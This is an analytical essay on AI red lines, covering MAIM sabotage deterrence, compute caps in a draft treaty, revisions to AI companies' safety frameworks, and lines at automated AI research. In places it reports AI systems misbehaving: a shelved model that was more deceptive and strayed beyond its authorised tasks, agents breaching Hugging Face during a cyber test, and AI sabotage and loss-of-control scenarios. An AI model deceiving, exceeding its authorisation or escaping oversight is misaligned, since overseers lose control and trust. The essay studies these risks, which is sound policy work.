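Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for the United States and China to deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. One example of where to draw the line is automated AI research. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues for drawing lines much earlier because that one would come too late and could be eroded by salami tactics.

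MIRI argues more broadly that an AI model's abilities are hard for another country to monitor. Developers can't predict exactly what their next model will do, and they can improve it considerably after training. A foreign government would have to learn what the model can do through spies. MIRI therefore suggests drawing the line at the advanced factories that make AI chips, or at gathering large numbers of chips in data centres.

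These lines do well on several of the five tests. A large data centre is hard to hide, takes a deliberate decision to build and uses a noticeable amount of electricity. But it is only indirectly linked to the danger, since it can also run existing models for customers, and MIRI accepts that its approach would delay some of AI's benefits.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, turn the idea into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, which makes this threshold a red line in the full sense. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The researchers set the training limit low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous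 model, and setting it too high could be disastrous. Training DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B would have been illegal under the treaty. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for this.

The chip limit would make cheating slow. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴.

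Better training methods would shorten that time. If efficiency kept tripling every year, then after three years the same 16 chips could match today's 10²⁴-operation model in about two months. Legal training runs just below the ban would also improve, and in a little over four years they could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today. Scher and colleagues expect models at their limit to become more capable even before a treaty takes effect. Their draft therefore also prohibits research into more efficient training and lets governments change the thresholds later. Inspectors can count chips and measure a building's electricity use, but they would find it much harder to detect whether a few researchers with a small computer had found a better training method.

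## How have AI companies' capability thresholds changed as models approached them?

A capability threshold should keep its meaning better than a compute threshold because it is defined by the dangerous ability itself, however little compute a developer needs to reach it. But the developer that must respond to the threshold also defines it and can redefine it as its models improve. Anthropic published nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI substantially revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and was rewriting it again by August 2026. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reached version 3.0 in September 2025.

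Many of the revisions gave the companies more freedom. The largest came in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause even if its rivals didn't. Anthropic has explained most of its changes, and some of its reasons are good. A weaker written promise doesn't always mean less restraint, since both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed work on new models for safety reasons later in 2026.

| Date | Framework | Main change |
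|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Promises to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Replaces preset tests with an argued case |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, second version | Allows looser requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Excludes more insiders from a security standard |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Removes numerical benchmarks, adds a threshold for harmful manipulation |
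| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Withdraws the unilateral promise to pause |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | Redefines two thresholds, gives an oversight trust more power |

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) matched levels of ability with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic called these AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, so each new level was a potential red line. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

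### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for their scores to distinguish them. According to the system card (a safety document) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model saturated all of the company's current tests of cyberattack skill and most of its automated tests of AI research skill. On the Cybench cyberattack benchmark, it solved about 100 per cent of the tasks when given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic expected to stop using the saturated AI research tests.

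A model that gets a perfect score on a test may still be well short of the threshold or already past it, because the test can't measure how far the model's ability exceeds it. Finding out requires a harder test, which someone has to build while the company is waiting to release the model.

Anthropic had loosened its testing rules before this. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says that in an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter deadline had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. A fourfold rise in effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in training) would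 still trigger new tests sooner.

The same revision dropped a safety margin. Anthropic was supposed to design its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of a threshold. It hadn't done so in one area, and it concluded that the science of testing was too immature to determine precisely how large a margin it needed. That was probably true, but not knowing how far away a danger lies is usually a reason to keep a wider margin.

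### Rewritten definitions

Google DeepMind made its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research less specific when it moved from version 2.0 to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI, compares the two versions. The new version changed "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", removing both the example figure and the baseline years.

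The new wording leaves out both the number and the fixed starting point. If the pace of progress rises by 30 per cent a year, after three years it will be about 2.2 times the original pace (1.3³), which would pass the old threshold. But each year's pace is only 1.3 times the previous year's, so a company that counts recent years as "historical" might see no substantial acceleration, making the same mistake as the parents in Schelling's example, who compared each step only with the one before.

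Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had two cyberattack thresholds with numerical benchmarks, which version 3.0 replaced with one general definition. The company said at the time that it was sharpening its definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict governance. The revision also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, so it did not only loosen the framework. SaferAI's researchers still found no clear justification for the loss of detail.

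Some rewritten definitions are stricter in one way and looser in another. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. On 26 May 2026 it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The current text covers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, which is much smaller than a state programme. But the threshold is met only if the model can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists and the weapon could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discloses this change and the revised threshold for AI-accelerated research in a section near the front.

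*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) traces how Anthropic dropped its category for cyberattacks. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said that AI able to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" could pose serious risks, but that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". It removed the category in version 3.0 without settling either. Anthropic still tests for cyber skills, but its policy no longer ties a safeguard to the results.

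Version 3.0 took effect in the same month that Opus 4.6 saturated the cyber tests. The timing doesn't prove that one caused the other, and Anthropic had never set a firm cyber threshold to move. In the current version, Anthropic says more generally that it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. That version's table of thresholds still has no entry for cyberattacks.

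### Weaker responses

A company can also leave a threshold where it is and promise to do less when a model reaches it. The first version of Anthropic's policy automatically required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more tests and faster preparation. It said it had chosen the threshold while still working out what the threats were, and no longer believed that these abilities, at the levels it first had in mind, called for the stronger safeguards.

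OpenAI's April 2025 revision included a clause that lets it loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical article on an anonymous blog. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

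Two companies that both kept to the condition about staying ahead of the rival could not drive each other's standards down, because each would have to stay above the other. A company without such a condition could still lower the others' standards to some extent. Anthropic's version 2.2 also allowed for lower safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 permits similar reasoning about marginal risk. All three companies had therefore given themselves a way to lower their safeguards in response to a competitor before any of them withdrew a promise to stop.

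Anthropic made a much smaller change in May 2025, when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard sets out which attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing a model. Version 2.1 of the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most capable employees working for a foreign government. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective on 14 May, also excluded sophisticated insiders acting for themselves and all other state-compromised insiders. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote.

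Anthropic's reason was that neither danger covered by the standard depended much on theft by employees. Help with weapons would become a serious threat if large numbers of people could use an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards on almost any subject, than from theft. Few employees would be able to steal a model, so excluding them would make little difference. For automated AI research, the main concern was sabotage by the AI system inside the company, which requires no theft.

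The argument about weapons is incomplete because an employee could steal a model and publish it online. Everyone would then have access to a copy without safeguards, and Anthropic could not recall it. With a jailbreak, the company can at least try to block it after finding out. The change is therefore reasonable only if such a theft is very unlikely.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's promise to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve what had not and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

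Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to society depends on what every leading developer does. If one paused development while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to work for the public benefit. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its practical reasons were that it could not yet say in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a future threshold, or which safeguards would be enough, and that it had found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid.

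Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning ones that meet its threshold for AI-accelerated research. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is handling the risks well, it will delay until it handles them as well as they do. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, the situation that led Anthropic to change the policy. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

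### From test results to judgement

The first version of Anthropic's policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 the company began to require an argument that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. It explained that preset tests might miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These objections are fair, but outsiders can check a score more easily than an argument.

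When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, one of its capability thresholds was the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Most of its automated tests were too saturated to be useful, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Eleven thought the model was unlikely to replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. Three thought it likely, and two thought it could already do so.

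Anthropic then contacted the five who had disagreed, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. Each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The final count was 0 out of 16. The follow-up may well have corrected misunderstandings, but Anthropic didn't go back to the 11 whose answers favoured release, some of whom might also have misunderstood the threshold.

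On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed this threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It supplemented those assessments with a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write such a report for every clearly more capable model. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to produce a similar analysis, so it did much of that work while maintaining that the model hadn't crossed it.

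Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee who oversees the policy, make the final judgement about risk. If they justify going ahead with a model largely by comparing it with competitors' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the decision.

OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves all final decisions to the company's leadership, including whether to accept the remaining risk, although a board committee can reverse them. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 named three internal councils with a role in these decisions, while version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Accounts also differ on who does this work at OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI's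 reply that the team still exists.

Judgement can account for dangers that nobody thought to test for, but unlike a simple numerical limit, it can also be influenced by a launch date.

### How the frameworks compare

SaferAI's study, first published in December 2025, is the most detailed attempt to measure what the frameworks commit companies to. SaferAI scored 12 frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave equal weight to four areas: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher gave the first scores in three areas and another in the fourth, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise.

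Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20, the median was 18 and the lowest score was 8. A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk it would tolerate. Without such a statement, it is hard to prove that a later version of a framework allows more risk.

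The scores measure what companies write down, which may differ from what they do. A company also gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is much too high. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, so Anthropic's score doesn't reflect the February 2026 rewrite.

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues asked whether the companies' thresholds could be made comparable. They cite METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found capability thresholds in nine of 12 published policies and conditions for halting development in eight. They also compare how the leading companies word their thresholds for cyberattacks.

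| Company | Cyber threshold | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None since February 2026 | – |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The harm that would result |
| OpenAI, High | Removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations | What the model can do |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | What the model can do |

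OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same danger, but a model could reach one before the other. Neither of the other companies has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level.

To put such thresholds on one scale, Anterola and colleagues convert each into expected harm. For each kind of attack,

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

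The harm due to AI is this figure with AI minus the same figure without it, summed over all kinds of attack. This total is then multiplied by an exposure factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's own service, less than 1 for one restricted to trusted customers, and possibly more than 1 for one whose weights anyone can download.

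Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed and each success causes $1 million of harm, for a total of $200 million. If AI raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the total rises to $450 million, so AI adds $250 million. Releasing the model only to trusted customers, with an exposure factor of 0.2, would reduce that addition to $50 million. Releasing downloadable weights, with a factor of 2, would raise it to $500 million. The company could therefore cross a threshold of $300 million by changing how it releases a model, even if the model's abilities stayed the same.

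The method also shows how small improvements compound. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every necessary stage does, so the chances multiply. If an attack has ten stages and each succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the attack succeeds about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). If each stage succeeds 90 per cent of the time, that rises to about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). A company that tested the stages separately would see a modest gain on each, even though the chance of a successful attack had more than tripled.

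The main weakness is the data. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of harm a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024, about a thirtieth as much. Someone setting a threshold as a percentage of existing harm could therefore move it thirtyfold by switching estimates. The other inputs to the researchers' cyber model are their own illustrative assumptions, and they found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons.

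### Correction or erosion?

Companies should change their frameworks as they learn, so a change alone isn't evidence of bad faith. But SaferAI's researchers point out that when a company doesn't publish its reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it learned something or weakened its framework.

A company that revises a threshold long before it tests its next model can't know whether the revision will help that model pass. xAI's timing was worse. According to SaferAI, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber skills. The final version, published in August, had no such thresholds. The earlier text was only a draft, but the dates are reasonable grounds for suspicion.

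If a company's early mistakes were equally likely to be too strict or too loose, five corrections in a row would all loosen the rules only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). This is a rough guide, because a company may have made its first version strict on purpose. Anthropic has both loosened and tightened its rules. It tightened them by adding thresholds in October 2024 and March 2025 and, in April 2026, by giving its trust the power to demand outside reviews of its risk reports.

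What replaced the old protection, and does it guard against the same danger? Did anyone who would not benefit from a faster release approve the change?

| | Security standard, May 2025 | Promise to pause, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Eight days before the first model that needed the standard | Before any model forced a pause, but two weeks after Anthropic reported difficulty ruling out a threshold |
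| Direction | Looser | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
| Replacement | None against the excluded attackers | Risk reports, public goals and conditional promises to delay |
| Approval | Anthropic's board, in consultation with its trust | The same |

The security change looks like a small case of erosion. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard on 22 May 2025, as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. It must have known by 14 May that it might soon have to meet the standard. Its argument about insiders didn't rely on any new discovery and would have been just as good when it published version 2.1 six weeks earlier. In the company's favour, engineers often learn which requirements are excessive only by trying to meet them, and Anthropic recorded the change, explained it and put the rest of the standard into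 effect.

The February 2026 change is harder to classify, because Anthropic's main argument doesn't depend on any test result. If pausing alone really would let careless competitors take the lead, the old promise to pause was a mistake and withdrawing it was a correction. But a pause would have kept the company from adding to a danger, and the risk reports that replace it only disclose the danger. The new policy requires a report every three to six months, with an outside review in some cases. It also includes a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments".

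Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal of finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, with an automated system. Better safeguards make a pause less likely to be necessary, but they don't oblige anyone to pause if the safeguards fall short.

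The change was not salami tactics. Anthropic removed the promise openly, in one step, and gave its reasons, so critics had a definite decision to oppose. The smaller changes before it are closer to Schelling's pattern. By February 2026, Anthropic had already replaced preset tests with argument, reserved the right to lower its safeguards if competitors did, and turned to a staff survey when its tests stopped working. Each of these changes left the promise in place but made a model less likely to trigger it. Anthropic published four more versions of the policy by July 2026, and its policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists the last of them, version 3.4, as current (Anthropic, 2026).

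### When companies have held back

The best evidence that companies don't always loosen their thresholds as models approach them comes from OpenAI in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 18 August 2026) reported that a model called Astra had also come close to the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI was adding monitoring that would require about 20 per cent more compute. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, August 2026) reported that the company had paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks.

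Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. A company determined to avoid its own red line could have called the evidence inconclusive. But in its 2025 framework, OpenAI had also promised to halt further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It responded by preparing stronger safeguards for Astra's release, so in practice the red line worked more like an ordinary threshold. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework after Astra had come close to the threshold, which makes the timing suspect by the first of the four questions.

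OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

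Giving up a planned release is costly, so this decision is stronger evidence of restraint than any wording in a framework. It is weaker evidence that capability thresholds work, because the company withheld the model for its behaviour, while the thresholds concern what a model can do. A company may also find it easier to withhold a model that misbehaves, which customers don't want, than one that is dangerous because it is so capable.

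OpenAI has since tried to turn some of this practice into rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify this. By then it had paused training a second time. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it described separate protections for research, internal use and public release, and said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

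Anthropic also held back though no threshold required it to. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model from November by at least six weeks. Chief executive Dario Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety and related projects. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reports a training delay, but *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release.

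Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety researchers and campaigners, and that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors evidently didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster, which weakens the argument that competition makes any pause too damaging, though they might have reacted very differently to a year-long pause. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the aim was a "higher standard of safety". Anthropic had made clear in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and it can also decide when to resume.

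## Can a red line be drawn at AI that does AI research?

Many advocates of AI red lines want one at the point where AI systems can do AI research themselves. They fear a feedback loop in which each generation of AI speeds up the research that produces the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in the 1960s and called it an intelligence explosion.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger arrive sooner. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. A red line at automated AI research would therefore protect against many dangers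 at once, which helps explain why scientists meeting in Beijing in 2024 and some members of the US Congress have called for limits on AI that improves itself.

### From assistance to full automation

Seventeen of the participants expected roughly the same path. At first, AI makes researchers faster, but people still have to oversee its work, which limits the gain. Next, it handles parts of a project alone while people set the direction. Finally, AI systems carry out whole cycles of research on their own. A professor predicted that by then "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would do all they could to remove people from the process. A company could drift into this by removing one human check at a time to save a few hours, without ever deciding to automate everything.

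A clear line can't be drawn where AI starts helping with AI research, because AI researchers already use AI every day. A line at the other end, where people do none of the work, looks more promising, since "no people" is as simple as "no gas". A rough calculation shows that research also speeds up most sharply near that end. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. If people still do a fraction h of the original work, research goes 1/h times as fast.

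| Share of the work people still do | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 100 |
| None | Human time no longer sets a limit |

Real research would speed up less, because experiments also need computing power, which participants mentioned as a constraint in 11 interviews. But the table shows that a human share of zero differs in kind from any other share. One researcher at a leading company said that human time would then no longer be "one massive binding constraint".

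The table also shows that a company could keep people on 1 per cent of the work and make its research up to a hundred times faster without crossing a line drawn at zero human work. It could also employ one person to approve every experiment without reading the proposals, and truthfully say that a human was involved. Full automation does well on the first of the five tests in the earlier section on durable lines, but badly on most of the others. Outsiders can't see it happen inside a data centre, a company can easily deny it, and much of the danger may come before it.

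Participants suggested some earlier milestones. One was the point at which a model can judge its own answers well enough to improve without human help. This could be the real turning point, since two participants thought AI would find it easy to produce research ideas but hard to tell which were good. But judgement improves gradually, like any other ability. Another milestone was a demonstration in which an AI system trains a small model, of about seven billion parameters, almost entirely on its own. That would be a definite event but harmless, so a government would find it hard to justify a severe response.

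### Deterring a recursion by sabotage

The best-known attempt to put a red line near the end of the path is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. It introduced MAIM, the proposal for deterrence by sabotage discussed under compute. Its main example of something to deter is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without people, each generation building the next.

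In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of AI deterrence. They argue that if a state were about to obtain superintelligence, other powerful states would want to sabotage the project, whether or not anyone had proposed a theory of deterrence. A state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to neutralise other countries' nuclear weapons, and no promise of peaceful intentions would reassure them. The state might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival states to say in advance what would provoke them and to start with mild measures. The measures could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

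MIRI tested the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three are that the rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, the defender can monitor the line, and both sides understand where it is. The other four are that the defender is able to carry out its threat, that it is willing to do so, that the penalty exceeds the gain from crossing the line, and that the rival responds to costs and benefits.

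MIRI's central objection to the line is that AI's contribution to research "will increase smoothly over time", so a rival can approach full automation without taking any step that clearly justifies an attack. MIRI also worries that little time would remain once the line was crossed. A company can use the same AI systems to write ordinary software one month and develop a decisive weapon soon afterwards, and recursive self-improvement might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond.

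The threat is also supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to find out whether the rival has crossed the line that would justify the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully autonomous research is "distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D", so the line marks a difference in kind. They say sabotage would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation without people. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. They agree that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vague, but think a less vague term would be enough to begin with, and that governments could clarify it as they talked.

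The reply about full autonomy holds for the extremes, since nobody would confuse a programmer using an AI assistant with a data centre running itself, but it barely addresses the cases in between. MIRI is concerned about a rival that stops just short of full autonomy, or keeps a few people nominally in charge. Under the definition, that rival could argue at every step that it had not crossed the line.

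Hendrycks and Khoja support their claim about imprecise lines with two analogies. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The second analogy is the law, which relies on deliberately vague words such as "reasonable". They consider tax law, which tries to be exact, particularly fragile.

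The power grid is good evidence that a vague threat can deter a large, sudden act, though rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. It is weaker evidence that such a threat can deter small steps. Foreign hackers have repeatedly broken into the networks of American utilities and other infrastructure without provoking anything like a nuclear response. Those intrusions don't cause a blackout unless someone makes a separate decision to cause one. In AI research, the small steps can add up to the dangerous result without any such decision.

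The history of American chip controls supports what Hendrycks and Khoja say about exact rules. Nvidia could design the A800 and the H20 to fall just under the limits because the government had published the numbers. That would have been harder under a rule against "chips useful for advanced AI". But vague legal terms work because a court decides what they mean, both sides usually accept the ruling, and earlier rulings guide later ones. The United States and China have no such court for AI. Each would judge the other's conduct from incomplete intelligence, and a country might learn that its rival had judged it in violation only when its data centre stopped working.

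Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a state can use early, mild sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far. They also say that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible. Each claim may be true of some attacks, but one attack can't easily do both. A government that can't tell whether an enemy made its training run fail, or which enemy did, learns very little about where the line is.

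### Can states see enough, and do enough?

Two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into a large one, and that the companies expect this too. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Wildeford and Delaney also suspect that governments lack the foresight to take aggressive measures in time. On this point Hendrycks and Khoja seem more persuasive about spying than about sabotage, because intelligence agencies routinely watch rival technology, but a leader must still approve an attack that could start a war.

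Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can't observe each other's AI development well, and that a sudden advance might surprise them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both points but say they apply to any race to superintelligence. That is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work, because a state that threatens to respond to a particular activity has to be able to see it. If it can't, it must either attack on suspicion or miss its chance to act.

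The two sides also disagree about how much time there would be to respond to a recursion. David Abecassis suggests that it might take days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. If it turns out to be too fast, Hendrycks and Khoja would use the inspections that MAIM calls for to enforce earlier red lines, which brings their position much closer to MIRI's.

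Sabotage might also fail to deter even if states could see everything. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND observe that a country that stops its project out of fear loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose a project costs C, superintelligence would be worth G to the government that builds it, and sabotage has a probability p of stopping it. If the project is all the government can lose, trying is worthwhile whenever

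(1 − p) × G > C.

Sabotage therefore deters only if p is greater than 1 − C/G. A government that values superintelligence at a hundred times the project's cost will be deterred only if sabotage is more than 99 per cent likely to succeed.

MIRI doubts that sabotage can be anywhere near that reliable. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it. A state might have to threaten targets beyond the project to deter a determined rival, which would greatly raise the risk of war.

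Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a rival that carries on. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and it might choose less provocative methods. If it refused every request for transparency, others would learn more about its intentions. These are real benefits, but slowing a rival is a more modest aim than holding a red line.

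### What 25 researchers thought

Field and colleagues invited 182 AI researchers to be interviewed and spoke to 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025, before the acceleration of 2026. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The interviewers asked whether there should be any red lines for AI that does AI research. They defined a red line as a limit whose crossing should trigger "a big response by AI developers or governments".

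Field and colleagues found that the participants disagreed about whether such lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. One was the trade-off from the opening section, that a more precise line fits the danger less well. For example, a limit on a programming benchmark is easy to check, but a model could exceed it and still be unable to choose a worthwhile experiment.

A second problem was enforcement. A researcher at a leading company thought it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules, and some participants feared that governments would need unacceptable surveillance. The third problem was timing, since a line could be drawn too early and block useful work, or too late to be useful. One company researcher expected fixed thresholds to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might pass them without much happening. That researcher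 welcomed this drift, but people who expect a threshold to look silly when they reach it will be ready to explain it away.

Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Five clearly said, often without being asked, that they preferred this to fixed limits. Transparency would also help if companies don't release their models capable of AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer on this, half thought companies would keep such models for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Outsiders who test only released models would then miss the ones that matter most. But reports don't stop a company from automating its research, so transparency can support a red line but not replace it.

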